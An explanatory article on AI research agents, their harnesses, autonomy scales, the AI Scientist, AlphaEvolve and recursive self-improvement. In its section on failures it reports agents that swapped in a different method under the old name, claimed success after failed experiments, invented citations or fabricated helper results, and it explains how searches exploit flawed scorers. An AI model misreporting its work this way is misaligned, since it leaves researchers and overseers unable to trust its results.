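# AI systems that do scientific research, and how their discoveries feed back into AI

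## Research agents and the loop back into AI

A research agent is an AI model that pursues a research goal over many steps by choosing and using tools. These agents now search the scientific literature, write and run code and, in some laboratories, operate the equipment. Scientists use them in mathematics, computing and biology, and some agents do research on AI. When an agent finds a cheaper way to train AI models, the company running it can train a more capable model for the same money, and an agent built on that model may be a better researcher than its predecessor.

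This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people mean quite different things by the term. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that Anthropic has not reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and OpenAI says some of that is already happening. Most of the evidence concerns cases between these two definitions, where AI systems do part of the work and people do the rest.

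### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting the numbers in its network (the weights) to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and to work through a problem before answering. The resulting model can explain a proof or write a program, but it keeps nothing from one call to the next and outputs only text or other data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a "stateless text-completion engine".

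A harness is the software around a model that gives it the tools, memory and sequence of steps it lacks on its own. A tool is anything outside the model that an agent can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a database or a laboratory robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the goal and the notes so far, and the model outputs text that specifies an action, such as a search query or a short piece of code. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the notes and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

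*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) splits the harness into eight components and illustrates them with an agent that does research through a web browser. The agent's harness holds a search plan with a rule for stopping, passes the model the question and the retrieved pages, offers actions such as extracting text from a PDF, and carries standing instructions (prefer primary sources, flag conflicting evidence). A sandbox confines the agent to certain websites and one project folder, and a permission rule makes it wait for a human before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file. Of the remaining two components, one checks that the cited pages support the final claims, and the other saves the state of the work after each stage so that a failed page request doesn't make the whole run fail.

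The choice of harness can matter about as much as the choice of model. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one. Gertler and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of a set of mobile programming tasks in one harness and 2% in another, but the set had only 50 tasks, so the difference is six solutions against one. Better evidence comes from 169 software-repair tasks, where a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

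Some of these gains come from spending more time and money. In one comparison, a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that didn't work, while a fuller harness with several agents, built around the same model, spent 6 hours and $200 on one that did. Coding agents also now write parts of their own harnesses, which gives them a way to improve themselves without training.

### Which parts of research a human still does

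Research in most fields passes through the same stages. A researcher picks a question, forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, analyses the results and writes a report, and then someone, preferably another researcher, checks it. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) groups most of these stages into three phases: finding a hypothesis, designing and executing the experiment, and analysing and refining the result. Refining sends the work back to an earlier phase, since a surprising result usually calls for a new hypothesis or a better experiment. The paper counts simulations as experiments, and it finds that agents built on language models worked mostly in simulation and other computation.

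The natural way to grade an agent's autonomy is by which stages of research a human still does. King (2026) proposes six levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

| Level | What the system does | What humans still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs the calculations or searches that someone requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
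| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Control the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Poses its own sub-questions and takes them through to conclusions, within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
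| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing in the discovery process itself |

AlphaFold, probably the best-known success of AI in science, ranks near the bottom of this scale. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers at Google DeepMind won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But people chose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. AlphaFold doesn't pick which protein is worth studying, or propose an explanation and then look for an experiment that could refute it. It is a prediction tool that a research agent could use as one step among many. A low grade for autonomy doesn't make the science less valuable, and King also points out that a Level 5 system could produce trivial or wrong results.

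The AI Scientist shows how hard it is to grade systems at higher levels of autonomy. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describes a system that generates ideas for machine-learning research, writes the code, runs the experiments, drafts the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major conference, although the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the bar was low. The system appears to cover every stage on the list, but *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places it only at "human-verified, AI-executed" because humans still decide whether to believe the result. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust holds back autonomous science in general more than a lack of capability does.

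Some critics reject the word "scientist" for these systems. David Leslie of The Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, argues that a predictive model captures a small part of scientific practice, which has deep institutional and methodological layers.

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, provides a finer scale for AI research and development. It divides the work at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. At 5, it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

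Anthropic has since applied the scale to itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5. Level 4 means much less here than in King's table, because it describes one supervised task rather than a whole research programme.

The average also hides differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) grades the workflow its own developers used to build the open model ZGCM-1, on another five-level scale. It gives high autonomy to running experiments and deploying models, but rates the design of model architectures and learning algorithms two levels lower. That gap matters for the loop because those design tasks are where a discovery could make AI much cheaper to train.

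### From Adam to agents that study AI

Automated science is older than language models. DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements by combining chemists' rules with search. It used data that people had already collected, whereas Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and his colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, ran its own experiments. Adam represented competing hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast in formal logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way, though he is judging his own machine and acknowledges that it worked only in a narrow and highly structured domain.

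Language models removed much of that narrowness. Nobody has to translate a field into logic before an agent can start on it, because the model can process the papers as written and write code for whatever the next step needs. In 2023 Coscientist combined a language model with web search, code execution and automated equipment to design and perform chemistry experiments. The AI Scientist, which followed in 2024, did machine learning research.

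This connected the automation of science to an idea the British mathematician I. J. Good had put forward in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that this is certain, arguing that even full automation of the research need not produce an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if progress depends on something the machine can't supply.

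### One pass around the loop

Suppose an AI company sets an agent to speed up a routine that multiplies large tables of numbers during model training. The agent proposes variants, a program times each one, and after thousands of attempts the agent finds a variant that cuts the computing power needed for a training run by 20%. (AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does searches of this kind.) The same amount of computing power is now enough for a run 25% larger, which produces a somewhat more capable model. Engineers put that model into the agent's harness, and the improved agent starts on the next routine.

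The quantity that rises in this loop is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given level of capability. If the same capability takes 20% less compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen by 25%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the scale of the models and on whether the estimate covers only the initial training on text or also everything done to a model afterwards.

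Companies use compute in three ways, and the loop affects each differently. Training compute goes into the models that a company releases. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, often by training models that are never released. Inference compute runs finished models, including the research agents themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Josh You that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments. A faster training routine can therefore reduce the compute needed for many experiments as well as for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute companies devote to research.

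Any link in this chain can be weak. A routine that already runs at half its theoretical maximum can get at most twice as fast, however good the agent. And a large speed-up on part of a job is a smaller speed-up on the whole. If an agent makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A ten-week project might involve six weeks of coding and four weeks of waiting for experiments and discussing results. An agent that codes ten times faster would cut the coding to 0.6 weeks and the project to 4.6 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take four weeks, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

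Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. But the formula assumes a fixed job whose parts are done one after another. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort will probably attempt projects they would otherwise have skipped, and the formula leaves out the value of those projects.

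### Three open questions

The importance of the loop depends partly on what the agents can discover. A routine judged on speed is easier to improve because a program can score every attempt. New ideas about how models should learn are harder to find. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from the human technique, using thousands of dollars of computing time. These early results are based on a single paper, so they give little indication of how fast the gap is closing.

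AI progress would accelerate in a self-sustaining way if the findings improved AI enough for progress to speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from limited data, that the feedback is not yet that strong but is getting stronger.

When an agent improves a training method inside a company, the public doesn't find out unless the company publishes the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outsiders currently can't see what happens inside the labs, and it gives figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes.

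Outside inspection has also begun, but it is limited. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, study how far AI was accelerating its research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it.

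## How an agent runs a research project

A research project requires an agent to take hundreds of actions in a workable order, and the harness provides much of that order. The AI Scientist, a machine-learning research system that Clune and his colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, is a well-documented example. According to its co-developer Sakana AI, the first version started from working code that people supplied, such as a simple training run for a small language model. The later version writes its own starting code, and people give it only a broad theme.

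### From an idea to a finished paper

The system first writes proposals, each about as long as an abstract, that state a problem, a method and an expected result. It then searches academic databases and discards proposals that look too much like existing work.

In one example run, the agent looked for a way to stop neural networks from relying on shortcuts. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits may learn to rely on colour instead of shape if most of the sevens are red, and it will then fail on a blue seven. The agent proposed slowing down learning in the parts of the network that learn fastest, since those are probably learning the shortcut. It built a set of digits with misleading colours and tested the idea on them.

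The experiments have four stages. The agent first gets a basic version working, then tunes its settings (here, how strongly to slow the learning) until training is stable on at least two datasets. Next it runs the main experiments, and finally it does ablations, removing or changing one component at a time to find out which ones matter. The last two stages continue until the computing budget runs out.

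Within each stage, the agent runs a tree search in which each node is one attempt at the experiment. The model writes a plan and a script, and the harness runs the script for up to an hour. If the script crashes, the harness saves the error message and marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, a model that can process images checks the plots, and the node also counts as buggy if a plot is misleading or lacks a legend. The harness then extends several nodes in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node, which the model tries to repair. Otherwise it picks a working node that another model rates as promising, and the agent tries to improve on it. At the end of the stage, a model chooses the best node, and the next stage starts from it.

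The first version ran up to five experiments one after another, so a poor early choice could affect everything that followed. A tree keeps the alternatives available, at least until the end of a stage. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds (the starting numbers that make one training run differ from another), so the paper can report an average and a spread.

To write the paper, the model fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It runs 20 rounds of searches for work to cite and writes a reason for including each citation. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

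The last step is an automated review. A model writes five independent reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper. Clune and his colleagues compared these decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading conference. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees.

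Automated and human reviewers make opposite errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers, whose decisions were compared with those of a second committee, accepted only 17% of the papers that committee had rejected, but they turned down far more of the papers it had accepted than the automated reviewer did of the conference's accepted papers. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. For a system that can produce papers cheaply and in bulk, leniency is probably the worse error, since about half of the weak papers would get through.

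### What the workshop test measured

Clune and his colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers, with the organisers' permission, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. Two of the three fell short of the average acceptance threshold. The third scored above it, with 6, 7 and 6 (two weak accepts and an accept), and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated submission.

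A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference. This workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, so one acceptance is slightly below average, though three papers are far too few to support a conclusion. The workshop's focus on interesting negative results also helped, because the accepted paper reported one. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

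The researchers selected the papers but didn't edit them. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage and picked the final three for their fit with the theme, their formatting, and code that ran and correctly implemented the idea. They argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That seems right, but it also means that the test measured the best of a larger batch. The filter removed papers with incorrect implementations, which are one of the system's common faults. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, a press release from Clune's department, mentions neither the filtering nor the two unsuccessful papers.

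Peer review is also noisy. Researchers concluded from the NeurIPS experiments with two committees that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and add that a developer could submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Clune's team avoided that problem by using a single venue and reporting all three results.

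### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The AI Scientist needs few tools beyond a code interpreter and a database of papers. An agent looking for a drug may need databases of proteins, compounds and patents, as well as models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to its target. *Democratizing AI scientists using ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that offers more than 600 scientific tools to any language model through a single interface.

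Each tool has a specification in the same format, which gives its name, what it does, its inputs and the form of its output. One tool searches ChEMBL, a database of compounds, for molecules similar to a given one. Its only required input is the query, which can be a drug's name. Its two optional inputs are the minimum similarity (80 out of 100 by default) and the maximum number of results (20 by default).

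Putting 600 of these specifications in front of a model would use up much of the text it can process at once. ToolUniverse instead gives the model two operations, one for finding tools and one for calling them. The Tool Finder takes a plain-language request and can search in three ways. The simplest is keyword search, which scores each matching word by

relevance = TF × IDF × log(1 + QF)

where TF is how often the word appears in a tool's specification, IDF is higher for words that few specifications contain, and QF is how often the word appears in the request. A rare word like "docking" therefore counts for more than a common one like "data". A match in the tool's name counts double.

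Keyword search is fast, but it can miss a tool whose description uses different words from the request. Embedding search deals with this by converting requests and specifications into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the closest matches. The remaining option is to give a language model candidate specifications and ask it which tools to use and in what order. This works best for abstract requests with several steps, but the amount of text the model can process limits the number of candidates.

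Once the agent has chosen a tool, it sends the tool's name and inputs to the Tool Caller. The Tool Caller loads the tool, checks the inputs against the specification, runs the tool and returns the result. For example, if an agent gave the minimum similarity as "high" instead of a number, the check would fail and the agent would get an error message explaining why. It could then correct the request and try again.

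Gao and colleagues tried this on high cholesterol, using Google's Gemini CLI as the agent. The agent identified the enzyme that statins block, searched ChEMBL for molecules similar to the existing statin lovastatin, and ranked them. A human expert could give feedback along the way. The agent arrived at pravastatin, a statin already in use, and a second compound already patented for heart disease. Neither was new, and the ranking relied on predictions from computer models, but the agent had combined about a dozen specialised tools in a sensible search.

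Biomni, a biomedical research agent from Stanford, writes code to combine tools from a fixed set that its developers assembled for that field. A fixed set should be easier to test as a whole, and it gives the agent fewer chances to pick the wrong tool. ToolUniverse covers more fields and can generate new tools from a written description, but each new tool needs checking, which Gao and colleagues do with test cases and human experts.

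### Where long projects go wrong

A long project gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a project of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, a project of 100 steps would succeed 13% of the time. Agents can do better than this because they notice and repair crashes. Mistakes that don't produce an error message are more dangerous. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that reliability falls as projects get longer and more open-ended. It also distinguishes finishing a workflow from reaching conclusions that hold up under outside checks.

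In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) attempted four machine-learning projects with the simplest harness they could build. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, plans and evaluation, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

| Project | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between AI players that have never met | The agent kept returning to outdated software and wrote a skeleton of the method | Failed during coding |
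| Planning in an unpredictable simulated world | The agent replaced the proposed method with a simpler one | Failed at evaluation |
| A new way to train a model of a simulated world | The agent built a broken version of the method it was meant to beat | Failed at evaluation |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety training | The method didn't work, and the agents turned the project into a study of why | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025 |

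Agents4Science was an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, and it accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter test called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, grade the result. The researchers took two questions from NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits separately. The second was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, access to the open web, extra computing power for experiments, and $3,000 for calls to the model.

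The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers. They gave the personality paper a score of 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper a score of 1 out of 6.

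In both sets of experiments, agents drifted from their plans. In Trehan and Chopra's planning project, training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault and replaced the proposed tree search with a faster standard method. The new code worked and kept the old name, so a reader of the final results could easily have missed the change, but the evaluation agent caught it. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents also exceeded the page limit. The researchers think that agents follow instructions less closely as the harness compresses older notes to make room for new ones.

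Weak experimental design did more damage. In the third of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agent trained its copy of an existing method with dummy rewards of zero, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The copy performed 95% below the published benchmark, so any comparison with it was meaningless. In the planning project, the test was so easy that both methods scored almost perfectly, and the experiment used only one random seed.

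The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. Its tests were too small to justify that. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small test detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right only falls to 42%:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

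When an agent drops the idea at this point, the idea still has close to an even chance of working. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so this habit left them with the least interesting ones.

Each agent could send its draft to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviewer listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. The set-up may have contributed to this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had failed. It's also unclear how good the AI reviews were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

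Overclaiming is the fault that differs most between the two studies. Claude Code described Trehan and Chopra's work as "the first ever paper" in its area and reported success after experiments that had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to agents judging experiments from summary files instead of the raw logs. People had to tone down the claims in the paper that succeeded, so it is odd that Trehan and Chopra rated its writing as at least 95% AI on the conference's checklist.

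Kirgis and colleagues' agents were mostly too cautious. They gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers look better. The papers were so heavily hedged that the graders struggled to tell what the agents had found. But the TabPFN agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no signal inside the model could help, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". This is also overclaiming, though it may be harder to spot in a negative result.

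The AI Scientist is known to invent citations or get them wrong, even though it looks up its references in a database. A lookup can confirm that a paper exists, but the model can still describe it incorrectly. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues cited too few papers, with 36 references against 69 in the original TabPFN paper and 16 against 52 in the personality paper. False citations were not among the five main failures the researchers listed. They also found five cases in which a helper agent made up or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five.

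### What better models have fixed

Agents have improved the most at engineering. Trehan and Chopra's agents, running on models from 2025, repeatedly got stuck on outdated software and time limits. A year later, Opus 4.8 overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the harness, which the researchers patched. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators who follow the field closely beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get caught in errors they couldn't resolve. The two studies used different projects, harnesses and budgets, so the improvement can't all be credited to better models.

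Pilot runs offer a cleaner comparison. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 on the same two questions without extended reasoning, and those agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Extended reasoning improved both the literature review and the papers, but the main failures were the same with and without it.

Poor judgement about the research itself has been harder to fix. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex. This agent found a real-world dataset to test on, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It also spent nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The Opus agents had made the opposite mistake and left more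 than half of their money unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to improve the harness using logs from the pilot runs. It made broad changes based on a single run and didn't fix the underlying problems. An agent needs the same judgement about evidence to improve its own harness as to write a paper, so this weakness could slow that part of the loop too.

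These results should be treated as provisional because they come from five runs on two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and acknowledges that this could have influenced the design and the interpretation. The team published the reviews, and the logs for one of the two projects, so that others can check. It couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. More time probably wouldn't have fixed these papers, since the Opus agents left much of their budget unused.

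It is less clear how much these weaknesses matter for the loop. Kirgis and colleagues don't know what share of AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs. Much of that work may consist of improving a number that a program can measure, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks.

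## Searching for algorithms and proofs with automatic checking

An agent needs much less judgement about its own results when a program can check them. Most of its ideas can be bad, as long as it produces enough of them and the checks are reliable and take little compute. In computing, the program often measures something such as running time. In mathematics, it may measure the size of an object that the agent has constructed, or check whether a proof is valid.

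### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system for this kind of search. A person decides what counts as a good solution, and AlphaEvolve looks for one. The person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer, which is a program that automatically marks each candidate and returns one or more numbers (higher is better). The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats a short loop:

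```
database = [starting program and its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose programs from database
    edit  = language model(task, parent, examples, their scores)
    child = parent with edit applied
    score = scorer(child)
    add child and score to database

return the highest-scoring program
```

The model writes each edit as a search-and-replace instruction that gives the exact lines to remove and their replacements. Novikov and colleagues used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many edits and a stronger one that occasionally produced a better edit.

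AlphaEvolve's database keeps some programs that score lower but work differently, and AlphaEvolve sometimes picks one of them as the parent. If it always picked the program with the highest score, the database would soon fill up with near-copies of that program, and the search would get stuck if the program turned out to be a dead end.

Scoring the edits can take more computing time than writing them. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate, so it starts each one on small, easy tests and continues only with those that do well. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of outputs from its model and changed at most about 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands of outputs and can change hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve also improves with a stronger model, whereas FunSearch did no better with a larger one, and this difference matters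 for how discoveries feed back into AI.

### Two rounds of a toy search

Suppose the task is to choose as many whole numbers as possible from 1 to 12 so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. Mathematicians call such a collection a Sidon set. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 qualify, because the distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. The scorer runs a program and checks every pair in the set the program returns. It gives the set one point per number, or zero if any distance repeats. In each round, the model proposes two edits to the program.

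| Round | Edit | Set the program returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None (the program returns a fixed list) | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 1 | Add 6 to the list | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 1 | Replace the list with a loop that goes up from 1 and keeps every number that repeats no distance | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 2 | Run the loop downwards from 12 | 12, 11, 9, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Run the loop in 1,000 random orders and keep the largest set | 1, 2, 5, 10, 12 | 5 |

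Adding 6 fails because 2, 4 and 6 are evenly spaced. The loop scores 4 and becomes the parent for the second round, where running it backwards doesn't improve the score but using the random orders raises it to 5. Five is the maximum for this range, but there is no way to tell that from the scores, so the search would continue until the budget ran out.

The winning edit turned a program that wrote down a set into one that searches for sets. AlphaEvolve used the same approach on many of its mathematical problems, giving each program the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Some programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at refining a construction that was already strong.

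### What AlphaEvolve found in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers). The textbook method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply each pair of blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. This method uses complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1, but it also works on matrices of ordinary numbers.

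The record of 49 multiplications had stood for 56 years, with some exceptions. Another AI system had already reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. Novikov and colleagues also mention methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications but don't carry over to larger matrices, because they can't be applied to blocks as Strassen's method can.

One multiplication in 49 is a saving of only 2%, but it compounds. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices means applying the method at six levels, and

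(48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88

so the new method takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The gain in speed could be smaller or disappear, since additions and moving data around also take time.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard program that searches by gradual numerical adjustment, and changed it through 15 successive edits. Some edits added random noise so that the search would explore more, and others pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. Across the different matrix shapes the team tried, AlphaEvolve improved on 14 known records. For 3×3 matrices, it only equalled the record of 23 multiplications, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

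The team also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, beat it in about 20% and fell short in about 5%. Many of the constructions it matched are probably already the best possible. The improvements varied a lot in size. In one packing problem, AlphaEvolve reduced the side of a large hexagon that holds a fixed number of smaller ones from 4.000 to 3.942, while in a problem posed by Paul Erdős it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The team chose the problems, so these percentages don't measure how often the method would succeed in mathematics generally.

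Others have since used AlphaEvolve to prove new results in theoretical computer science. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate two standard problems, one of them a version of finding the shortest round trip. Open-source copies of the method appeared quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on anything that only Google has. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to make its computing systems and the training of its models more efficient.

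### When the scorer is wrong

The search raises the score, whatever the score measures. If the scorer in the toy example checked the distances but not whether the numbers are whole, a program that returns 1, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7 would pass. Because there are infinitely many fractions between 1 and 12, the score could rise without limit even though the answers would be worthless.

This can happen by accident. One of thousands of edits may hit the gap, and the resulting program's high score makes it a likely parent for later programs, which then widen the gap. A flaw that would hardly matter for a person testing ten ideas can therefore dominate an automated search.

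The matrix search had a similar weak point. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so a slightly wrong method could appear to give the right product. The scorer therefore rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole number or half before checking it, which made the check exact.

HorizonMath, discussed in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), is a set of unsolved problems, some of which ask for an exact formula for a known quantity. The scorer accepts a formula if its value agrees with a reference number to many digits. A program could pass by containing that number, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. The marking then depends partly on a model's judgement, which a scorer was supposed to avoid. Scorers can also fail to recognise correct solutions, and in July 2026 the maintainers of another collection, FrontierMath: Open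 Problems, withdrew two problems because of this risk.

Writing a good scorer can be a research project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months, discovering constraints they hadn't known they needed to specify, before it produced valid solutions. Part of the human work therefore shifts from finding a solution to specifying what counts as a valid one.

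The scorer also has to reward partial progress. If it only reported whether a program had broken the record, nearly every candidate would score zero and AlphaEvolve would have no basis for choosing parents. The matrix scorer therefore also counted how many random starts reached the best result, so one program could rank above another before either set a record.

These requirements prevent AlphaEvolve from working on a lot of science, including problems that need physical experiments and most of pure mathematics. Finding a Sidon set of five numbers proves that five is possible, but searching for examples can't prove that a general statement holds for every number. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the vast majority of open problems in mathematics require that kind of general proof.

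### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check such a proof if it is written in a formal language. The most widely used one in this work is Lean, a programming language in which the statement, the definitions and the proof are all code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many wrong attempts came before it.

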